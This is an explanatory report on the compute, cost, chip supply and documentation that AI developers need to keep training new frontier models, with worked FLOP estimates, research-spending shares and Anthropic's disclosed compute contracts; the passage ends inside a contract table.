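# Can an AI developer keep training new frontier models? Compute supply, documentation and reproducibility

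## What does training a frontier model require?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at its time. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers regularly replace these models with new ones, and customers, investors and governments tend to plan as if this will continue. A released model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, and having that file is not enough to make a better model.

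A developer that released a model this month and wants to train a better one a year from now will need access to enough closely linked chips and the electricity to run them. It will also need money, suitable data, software that still works on whatever chips it has by then, people who understand that software, and some record of what worked and what failed last time. It can lose any of these within a year. The better model must be a new generation rather than a small update to the existing one. A new generation uses substantially more compute (computing work) than the last model or a substantially changed method.

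### The steps and the inputs

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers, developers and data workers first gather raw material from across the internet, clean it, remove duplicates and put it into a standard form, which can take a great deal of labour. In pretraining, the model processes this material. With text, it mostly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers shape the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training needs less compute than pretraining but much more human work, although machine-generated data is reducing the labour.

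A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model's parameters on a group of connected chips. The final training run is the pretraining and post-training that produce the released model. Developers also spend compute on experiments and abandoned attempts. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) examined three companies and found that this work and other research made up most of their R&D compute spending.

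The chips have to be connected because no single one can hold a large model. The H100, Nvidia's widely used data-centre chip, had 80 gigabytes of memory at launch (NVIDIA, 2022). A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results that training also has to store. So the software splits the model and the data across many chips, which must exchange partial results at every step. Links inside a server carry up to 900 gigabytes a second for each H100. Where links or memory are slower, chips sit idle. The H800, a variant of the H100, has the same peak arithmetic speed but worse memory and interconnect bandwidth, so Denain and Wu assumed that developers get less useful work out of it.

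Power demand scales with the number of chips. *Estimation*, a methods page from the research group Epoch AI, multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 (in 2025) for cooling and other building overheads. By this method, an H100 rated at 700 watts needs nearly 1.4 kilowatts, and 50,000 of them need about 69 megawatts.

Data, code and staff are harder to count. Data and code are part of the training stack, which is everything that goes into producing a model, including program settings and software versions, the hardware layout, and the procedures staff follow when something breaks. Much of the stack depends on the particular chips a developer has.

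### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Four quantities give the total:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × seconds

A chip's peak speed is the most arithmetic its maker says it can do in a second. Utilization is the share of that peak that goes into useful training arithmetic.

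A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 30% utilization for 90 days would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so the cluster's peak is 4.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At 30% utilization, it would average about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second over the 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days.

A run of that size is large but no longer exceptional. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's dataset was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, and extrapolating the trend gives around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The run would take 108 million chip-hours, which would cost between $160 million and $325 million at the rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed.

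*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a second formula that provides an independent check. A run's FLOP is approximately 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters active in each pass and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter for the forward pass, which makes the prediction, and four for the backward pass, which calculates how to correct it. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed count. By the same formula, the 50,000 H100s could train a model with 400 billion active parameters on about 48 trillion tokens.

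Utilization is the least certain number in the hardware formula because developers seldom publish it. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical of large distributed runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for pretraining on H800s. They assumed much less for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, because the model spends much of that stage generating text, which uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity. With the other three numbers held fixed, the example gives 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 15% utilization and more than three times as much, 1.9 × 10²⁶, at 50%.

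Utilization measured in actual runs tends to fall toward the low end. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a model roughly two thousand times smaller than the example, lists 21% utilization in pretraining, 14% while training on long documents and 8% in a later "mid-training" phase. The stages after pretraining used about 3% of that model's FLOP but, on the same figures, about 7% of its chip-hours. A FLOP total therefore understates how long the later stages occupy the hardware.

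The answer also depends on which hours are counted. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training the 70-billion-parameter version of the Swiss model Apertus took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours, excluding time lost to failures, downtime and early performance problems. That works out at roughly 32% of the chips' 16-bit peak, if their peak matches the H100's. The paper also estimates that a realistic schedule, overheads included, would be 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours, which lowers the figure to about 21%. At that rate, the 50,000 H100s would deliver 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, about a third less than in the worked example.

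Hardware failures account for some of the lost time. Erben and colleagues put them at about one every 30 minutes in a group of 100,000 chips. Developers save copies of the model's state, called checkpoints, so that a failed run can resume from the latest one. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in a failure. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting how long pretraining will take, adds the time for start-up, recovery after failures and saving checkpoints to the useful training time. Llama 3's training suffered a chip failure about every three hours. If the latest checkpoint had been half an hour old on average, the run would have repeated a sixth of its work. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 1% for the actual loss of utilization, so a team that handles failures well can keep the loss small. That skill is among the things a developer has to carry over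 to its next run.

### What a model five times larger would demand

Five times is roughly one year's growth at the frontier. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the fitted trend in the training compute of frontier models is 4.8-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1 to 5.6. A developer that trained the example model and wanted to keep that pace would need about 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the next one. Better utilization cannot supply this, since even at 100% the 50,000 H100s would manage only 3.8 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. The developer needs more chips, more time or faster chips. With H100s at 30% utilization, the options look like this:

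| H100s | Days | Power supply | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 90 | 69 MW | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 250,000 | 90 | 344 MW | 5.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 225 | 138 MW | 5.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 50,000 | 450 | 69 MW | 5.8 × 10²⁶ |

Each of the larger runs uses 540 million chip-hours, or $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion at the same rents.

The 450-day option needs no new hardware but is probably the least realistic. Training usually takes two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, who report the prevailing view that runs are unlikely ever to exceed a year. A developer fifteen months into a run would still be using the method it chose at the start, while its competitors had moved on to better ones. Longer runs have still supplied part of the recent growth in training compute. Epoch AI also estimated how much compute each run would have used if it had lasted exactly one year, and found that this amount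 grew 3.2-fold a year. Dividing 4.8 by 3.2 suggests that runs were lengthening by about half each year, though the two trends rest on different sets of models. At that rate, run length would grow from 90 days to a full year in about three and a half years. After that, all further growth would have to come from more or faster chips.

Using more compute also requires more data or a larger model. If the developer increases both by the same factor, the 400 billion parameters become about 900 billion and the 48 trillion tokens become about 107 trillion. Some of those tokens can be repeats or machine-generated text, but the developer still has to prepare them.

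All of this assumes that the next generation improves by using more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during use. A developer whose pretraining budget has stalled may still produce a new generation by changing its method, but the formula cannot predict whether it will.

### The same chip at two speeds

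A chip's peak speed is higher when it stores numbers at lower precision, because shorter numbers are quicker to multiply and move. NVIDIA states that 8-bit arithmetic doubles the H100's throughput compared with 16-bit and halves the storage, which puts its 8-bit peak at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If utilization stayed at 30%, the same 50,000 chips would do 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Neither Epoch AI's operation counts nor the formula 6 × N × D depends on precision, so a developer that makes 8-bit training work without harming the model can train the same model in about half the chip time. This is difficult because rounding errors build up over a long run and can make training numerically unstable.

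In 2025, Erben and colleagues described 16-bit formats as the industry standard, based on public information, and 8-bit formats as promising. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* now describes 8-bit formats as widely used for training at the major labs. If a developer does not disclose its format, an outsider's estimate of what its chips can train may be off by a factor of two.

This mistake is easy to make when an estimate takes its peak speed and utilization rate from different sources. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, calculates how many chips a run of 90 or 150 days would need. It uses the 8-bit peak speed for the H100 and the 16-bit peak for the older A100, then applies 55.2% utilization to both. On those assumptions, an H100 does more than six times the work of an A100. If both use 16-bit, the ratio is about 3.2,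 so a developer that had to train in 16-bit would need twice as many H100s as the study calculates.

The 8-bit peak is also the basis of the H100-equivalent, the usual unit for adding up different kinds of chip. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy. For example, in November 2026 it reported that the world's 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold. That comparison concerns the use of models, but training also depends on memory and links, which a count of peak operations leaves out.

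Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.74 million H100-equivalents in use by OpenAI in December 2025 and 615,000 by SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers. The 50,000 H100s in the worked example are about 3% of OpenAI's total. A run five times larger would need 250,000, or 14% of OpenAI's chips and 41% of SpaceXAI's. Both companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

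### Three meanings of continuity

When people ask whether a developer can keep training new models, they may have any of three things in mind. One is compute: whether the developer will have the chips, power and money for the next run when it wants to start. Another is know-how and records, which means a training stack that still works, staff who can operate it, and notes good enough to show why the last run succeeded. The last is reproduction by others, or whether an outside group could train a comparable model from what the developer has made public. (Repeating a run exactly, to the last bit, is a narrower problem.)

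An organization can have some of what it needs to train a frontier model and lack the rest. A cloud company may own 250,000 suitable chips but employ nobody who has ever kept a training run going on a tenth of them. A laboratory with excellent records may lose its chip contract. Whether others can reproduce a developer's work matters little to its own next run, since a company can continue for years while publishing almost nothing. Reproducibility matters a great deal if the developer closes or stops releasing models, because someone else may then have to continue the work.

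Public documents are therefore poor evidence about a developer's private records. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the pretraining documentation of 41 entries for models with downloadable parameters against 24 yes-or-no criteria. Only two entries met the criterion for reporting the compute of the final training run. In 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times and rose six. Outsiders trying to rebuild these models often have less to work from with each release. An audit of published documents cannot establish whether the developers' own records have also become less complete. Erben and colleagues assume that any major developer keeps careful accounts of its compute because compute is expensive. That is plausible, but an account of chip-hours contains much less than a record of why the run worked.

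## How much compute is spent between one model and the next?

At the rents assumed above, the run five times larger than the 50,000-chip example would cost between $0.8 billion and $1.6 billion, which covers only the final, successful run. Before that run, a developer also pays for experiments at several sizes, machine-generated training data, tests of ideas it then drops, and whole models it never releases. Research compute is all the compute used to develop models, including final training runs.

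A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so researchers test it at several sizes before they commit a cluster to it for months. Even small tests add up to a lot of compute. If each experiment takes 2% as much compute as the final run, two hundred of them take four times as much as the final run.

### Final runs in three companies' accounts

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Denain and Wu could estimate the split for MiniMax and Z.ai because both Chinese developers listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and published what they had spent on compute for research and development. Both had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could separately estimate what the final training runs cost. For OpenAI, the third company they studied, they reused an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

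MiniMax's spending figures run from October 2024 to September 2025 and Z.ai's from July 2024 to June 2025. A company pays for a model's development some months before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu set each period against the models that came out one quarter later. They took the size of each final run in FLOP, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

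The part in brackets is the useful arithmetic one chip does in an hour. For an H800 working in 16-bit at 25% utilization, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 11.2 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 an hour. The same amount of arithmetic in reinforcement learning at 5% utilization would cost five times as much, about $112 million. To allow for uncertainty in utilization and price, the study drew both at random from its assumed ranges 50,000 times (a Monte Carlo simulation) and looked at the spread of results. Each draw applied one utilization rate and one price to all the models, on the assumption that these depend more on the market and the period than on the model.

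| Company and period | Research compute spending | Share on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, Jul 2024–Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the other two developers, and all three spent over three-quarters of the money on something other than final training runs. The exact percentage for each developer is much less certain than these comparisons.

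MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. The company disclosed too little to determine the model's size, so its estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Denain and Wu put that at about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total. Dividing $18 million by the $32 million in the table gives more than half, but both figures are medians of skewed distributions, and their ratio need not equal the median share. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes research spending on video.

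The $5 billion for OpenAI is based on press reports. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) adds $3 billion for training models to $2 billion for research chips. The accounting charge for the chips was $1 billion, which Epoch AI doubled on the assumption that OpenAI was spreading their cost over two years. If OpenAI spread it over four, the total becomes $7 billion and the final runs' share falls to about 7%. Z.ai's disclosed figure covers only the fees it paid to outside compute services, not the hardware it owns, so its true share may also be lower than 12.3%.

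Final runs' share of spending understates their share of the computation, which is a bias in the other direction. Experiments leave chips idle between jobs and while someone debugs a failure, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy. If OpenAI's other research ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the FLOP and 9.6% of the money.

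Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and with three data points Denain and Wu drew no conclusion. If the same shares held for much bigger runs, a final run costing $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion would be part of a research budget of $3.5 billion to $17 billion. Such a budget usually produces several models, so a single successor would not have to account for all of it.

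### How fast the largest runs are growing

As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, close to the 4.8-fold rate used above. At fivefold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold over the period. Training costs have risen more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year, because chips keep getting cheaper for the performance they deliver. The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 is close to 5. A developer that stays on the trend therefore pays about 3.5 times as much for its largest run each year.

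Longer training runs account for part of this growth, but that part may end soon. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit that frontier developers would reach around 2027. After that, larger runs will take more of the chips that developers also use for experiments.

World supply sets a looser limit. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training compute. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. It also estimated that OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If all three quadrupled their fleets every year while the world total grew 2.6-fold a year, they would need every AI chip in existence after a little more than three years.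 So these developers can keep growing at the recent rate for perhaps two or three more generations before they have to slow down or the chip industry has to speed up.

### When the newer model takes less

The fivefold annual trend describes the largest training runs, but the best models have often come from smaller ones. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat rival developers' best models on benchmarks.

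OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Epoch AI considers this very likely, though the exact numbers are uncertain. Earlier versions of GPT had each used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that another step of that size would have required 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining.

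Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, then increased the return on extra post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods allow a developer to cut pretraining compute about tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a developer spends $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, with $2 million spent on post-training in both cases. The tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. The dollar amounts are even rougher, since Epoch AI estimates in a footnote to the same article that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $500 million.

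OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the main reason it didn't was time. Post-training a large model takes many experiments, which are slow because the model has to work through its training tasks repeatedly, and good post-training data takes a while to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw it as a disaster that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

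OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise by around 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to roughly $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for its flagship model, GPT-5, was smaller than the previous flagship's. Looking only at final runs would therefore give the false impression that OpenAI needed less compute than before.

The saving on the final run was probably temporary as well. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it after that would double the size of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5, unless good data or suitable reinforcement learning tasks ran short. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed first on its capabilities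 index in September 2026. That ranking is weak evidence of how much compute the model took, because GPT-5 also took the lead, with a smaller run than its predecessor's.

It is also getting harder to say where a final run begins. A developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the large model's training should count toward the small model's total. The large model's training counts toward the broader measure of research compute either way.

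### Training and customers draw on the same chips

Developers also need chips to run their released models for customers, which is called serving or inference. The most detailed public accounts of how one company divides its chips come from Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus required before a public share sale, which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

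Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of the $8.95 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million. Subtracting both leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

Because of that last item, the $5.93 billion covers somewhat more than research compute. Much of the internal use goes into building the next model. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. But the estimate would also include Claude drafting an email for the sales team, and it doesn't separate the two kinds of use. The agents' share is probably growing fast. Epoch AI found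 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It buys most of the capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, under contracts now worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the total available in any given month is nearly fixed. If serving had needed twice as much compute in the first half of 2026 and the total had stayed at $8.95 billion, the amount left for training, research and internal use would have fallen from $5.93 billion (66%) to $3.55 billion (40%).

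Spending on serving grew 2.3-fold in a year while the rest, excluding free access, grew about fivefold, and serving's share of the total fell from 44% to 27%. Anthropic described itself during this period as being in a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It could have sold more but chose to keep most of its chips on research. The shortage also affected users. When Anthropic announced a deal with Amazon for more capacity in April, it acknowledged that consumer growth had hurt reliability at peak hours.

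More efficient serving helps a developer meet customer demand without taking chips from training, and so does money. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute, more than in the whole first half. About $5 billion of that was for short-term capacity, which it said costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year agreements, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic attributed its swing from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million operating loss mainly to this short-term capacity, and it expects to use more of it in the near term. A developer with less cash would have had to take the chips from its next model or turn customers away.

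Other companies divide their compute differently. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also found that, of the two Hong Kong-listed companies, MiniMax spent nearly four times as much on research compute as on inference in 2025, and Z.ai about 20 times as much. Z.ai's ratio was so high mainly because it was selling so little.

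Customers' demands on the compute pool are likely to grow. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can serve is rising three- to fourfold a year while demand is rising about tenfold. Their comparison is informal. Developers' budgets are also growing less than tenfold a year. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You (2026) found that Anthropic's compute spending has been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If demand outgrows budgets by that much, developers will have to raise prices, leave some customers unserved or take compute from research.

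### What Anthropic's half-year would buy

Anthropic has not published how much of the $5.93 billion went to final runs, but the other companies' shares allow a rough illustration. If 10% did, that $593 million would pay for 297 million chip-hours at $2 per H100-hour. An H100 at 25% utilization does 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so the total would be about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly half of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶, the largest run that Epoch AI lists. Finishing such a run in 90 days would take about 137,000 H100s.

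The result moves a long way when the assumptions do:

| Share on final runs | Price per H100-hour | Utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.00 | 25% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 10% | $1.50 | 35% | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 10% | $3.00 | 15% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 5% | $2.00 | 25% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 22.6% (MiniMax's share) | $2.00 | 25% | 6.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 5% | $3.00 | 15% | 5.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 22.6% | $1.50 | 35% | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

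The lowest and highest rows differ by a factor of about 20. All the rows also depend on two other assumptions. If half the money had gone to reinforcement learning at 5% utilization, the estimate in the first row would fall to 1.6 × 10²⁶. If Anthropic trained in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization rate, that estimate would instead double to 5.3 × 10²⁶.

The price is the easiest of these to check. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running that many for the whole half-year would come to about 5.2 billion chip-hours, so the $8.95 billion bill works out to roughly $1.70 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's interval for the fleet size gives a range of $1.20 to $2.45. Anthropic was also adding chips during those months, which lowers the real figure, so $2 is more likely too high than too low. The comparison with an H100's rent is only approximate,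 because the bill covers Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's.

The share spent on final runs is the weakest assumption, because it comes from other companies and earlier years, and it also matters most for a successor. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilization, a single run of 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the 50,000-chip example, would cost $1.3 billion. That is 22% of what Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in six months, about the same share that MiniMax spent on all its final runs combined.

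## How do developers secure chips, and how firm are their contracts?

A company like Anthropic can afford $1.3 billion for a training run, but it also needs 250,000 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips, working on the day the run is due to start. That usually depends on an order somebody placed a year or more earlier.

### From the chip factory to the training run

Most companies that sell AI chips do not manufacture them. Nvidia and AMD design graphics processing units (GPUs), Amazon designs a chip called Trainium, and Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Broadcom produces for it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the silicon, printing the designs onto wafers in its fabrication plants, or fabs. A packaging plant then mounts each processor beside stacks of fast memory from other suppliers, and server makers build the packaged chips into racks. Nvidia's Vera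 Rubin NVL72, which Anthropic has ordered, is a rack of 72 linked chips. The racks need a data centre with cooling, network links and power.

By late 2026 data centres were probably the main bottleneck in compute supply. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, spoke in September of "a huge shortage of the power and labor" that AI needs, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner that is building a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York, competed for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium. Both asked the local union for travelling electricians, at extra cost. Lambda, a cloud company, failed to lease a site by the agreed date, so either side can now cancel a $34.9 billion contract, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё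 на $4,3 млрд* (2026).

Brown speaks for only one buyer, and chips were scarce too. In May, the market research firm IDC (2026) took Anthropic's decision to rent from SpaceXAI as a sign that the market for Nvidia capacity did not fully meet the largest developers' needs. But IDC explained the choice by saying that SpaceXAI could offer a larger, more concentrated block of power, buildings and chips than the specialist cloud companies, which suggests that data centre capacity was also a constraint.

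The shortage of power affects what kind of work a developer can do. Anthropic has begun to consider 200-megawatt sites, smaller than it originally wanted, and is now open to sites as small as 50 megawatts, supplemented by batteries and natural gas. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 50 megawatts can run about 36,000 chips and 200 megawatts about 145,000. The run with 250,000 H100s would need 344 megawatts. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so 200 megawatts might be enough for an equivalent run, but the smallest sites are better suited to experiments and serving customers unless the developer can link several together. Microsoft has been linking data centres in Atlanta and Wisconsin to do this, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025).

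Connecting a site to the grid is slow enough that US regulators have intervened. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need.

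### How long capacity takes to arrive

Lead time is the time between ordering computing capacity and being able to train on it. In an article with data up to mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated how it grows with the size of a developer's investment:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
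| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Larger orders take longer because they run into constraints further back in the supply chain. A developer that wants a few thousand chips can use machines that already exist, but one that wants a million may need a new building and power plant. For a $300 billion order, existing fabs may not have room. Upgrading a fab takes about two years because the equipment, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the fab then needs time to install it and raise the share of usable chips. Epoch AI estimated the time to build a new fab by taking the roughly three years of construction at TSMC's Arizona site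 and adding time for permits and other preparation.

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. This fits the table, where investment rises roughly 10,000-fold from top to bottom and lead time rises by four to five years. Later in the same article, Epoch uses eight months per tenfold increase as its central estimate and considers four plausible. It projects that OpenAI would reach a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2035, rather than around 2030 as recent growth alone would suggest.

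Project timelines vary widely. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, while Meta's planned Hyperion cluster, at over 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI also noted that it had left out the time needed to train enough workers, a constraint that Brown complained of a year later.

Anthropic usually waits 12 to 18 months for capacity, although a company with its compute bill, $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, would be expected to wait two to three years. This is probably because suppliers such as Google and Amazon start building before any one customer has signed, so part of the wait has passed by the time Anthropic orders. Developers wait longer for capacity that nobody has begun to build. Anthropic expects one large group of Google chips to arrive between 2028 and 2031.

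### Shortage and prices in 2026

Anthropic ran short of compute in late 2025 as demand for its coding tool Claude Code grew, and it limited free use and raised some prices. Other large buyers were competing for the same data centres. The leading cloud providers leased more than 7.4 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity in the third quarter of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen reported by WTOP News.

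By autumn 2026, Amazon and Microsoft had a backlog of customers, and Anthropic had signed dozens of contracts with cloud companies, chipmakers and former cryptocurrency miners. "Anthropic is gobbling up a lot of the capacity," Erik Bernhardsson, whose company Modal sells computing power, said in an Indian Express article. Epoch AI's figure of near-zero lead time for small renters predates this, so a group that needs a thousand chips for two months may now have to wait or pay more.

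Most prices are private, but one contract allows an estimate. Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, a London-based start-up, roughly $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts in West Virginia, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). That is $16.3 million a year per megawatt, or about $2.56 an hour for enough capacity to power one H100, which is within the $1.50 to $3.00 range assumed earlier for renting one. Nscale will supply newer Vera Rubin chips, which do much more arithmetic per watt, so Anthropic will pay considerably less than $2.56 an hour for the work of one H100.

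SpaceXAI may have supplied a large part of the $5 billion of short-term capacity that Anthropic bought in the third quarter. In May, SpaceX disclosed a rate of $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, but Anthropic may not class those agreements as short-term.

Supply is also growing, at the 2.5-fold annual rate given earlier, but chips can't be used for training until they are installed and powered. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. At Nscale's price, 7 gigawatts would cost about $114 billion a year.

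### What Anthropic signed

Anthropic's October S-1 describes in unusual detail how a frontier developer buys computing capacity. The table combines contract terms that Tom's Hardware reported from the filing with the higher minimum commitments to Google and Microsoft in the November amendment, which TNOnline reported in *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*.

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can leave |
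|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, on lease | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases; most capacity from 2027 | It cannot |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026–July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to correct |
| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Deliveries 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| Amazon | Amazon's cloud, including Trainium | At least $110 billion | May 2026–April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to correct |
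| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | $47.2–49.2 billion | November 2026–May 2033 | After an uncorrected serious breach, or for undelivered parts |
| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After missed delivery or availability targets, or a serious breach |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can now end $34.9 billion of it |
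| AMD | MI450 GPUs | Over $20 billion expected, no fixed sum | From 2027 | Only after a serious breach that AMD fails to correct |

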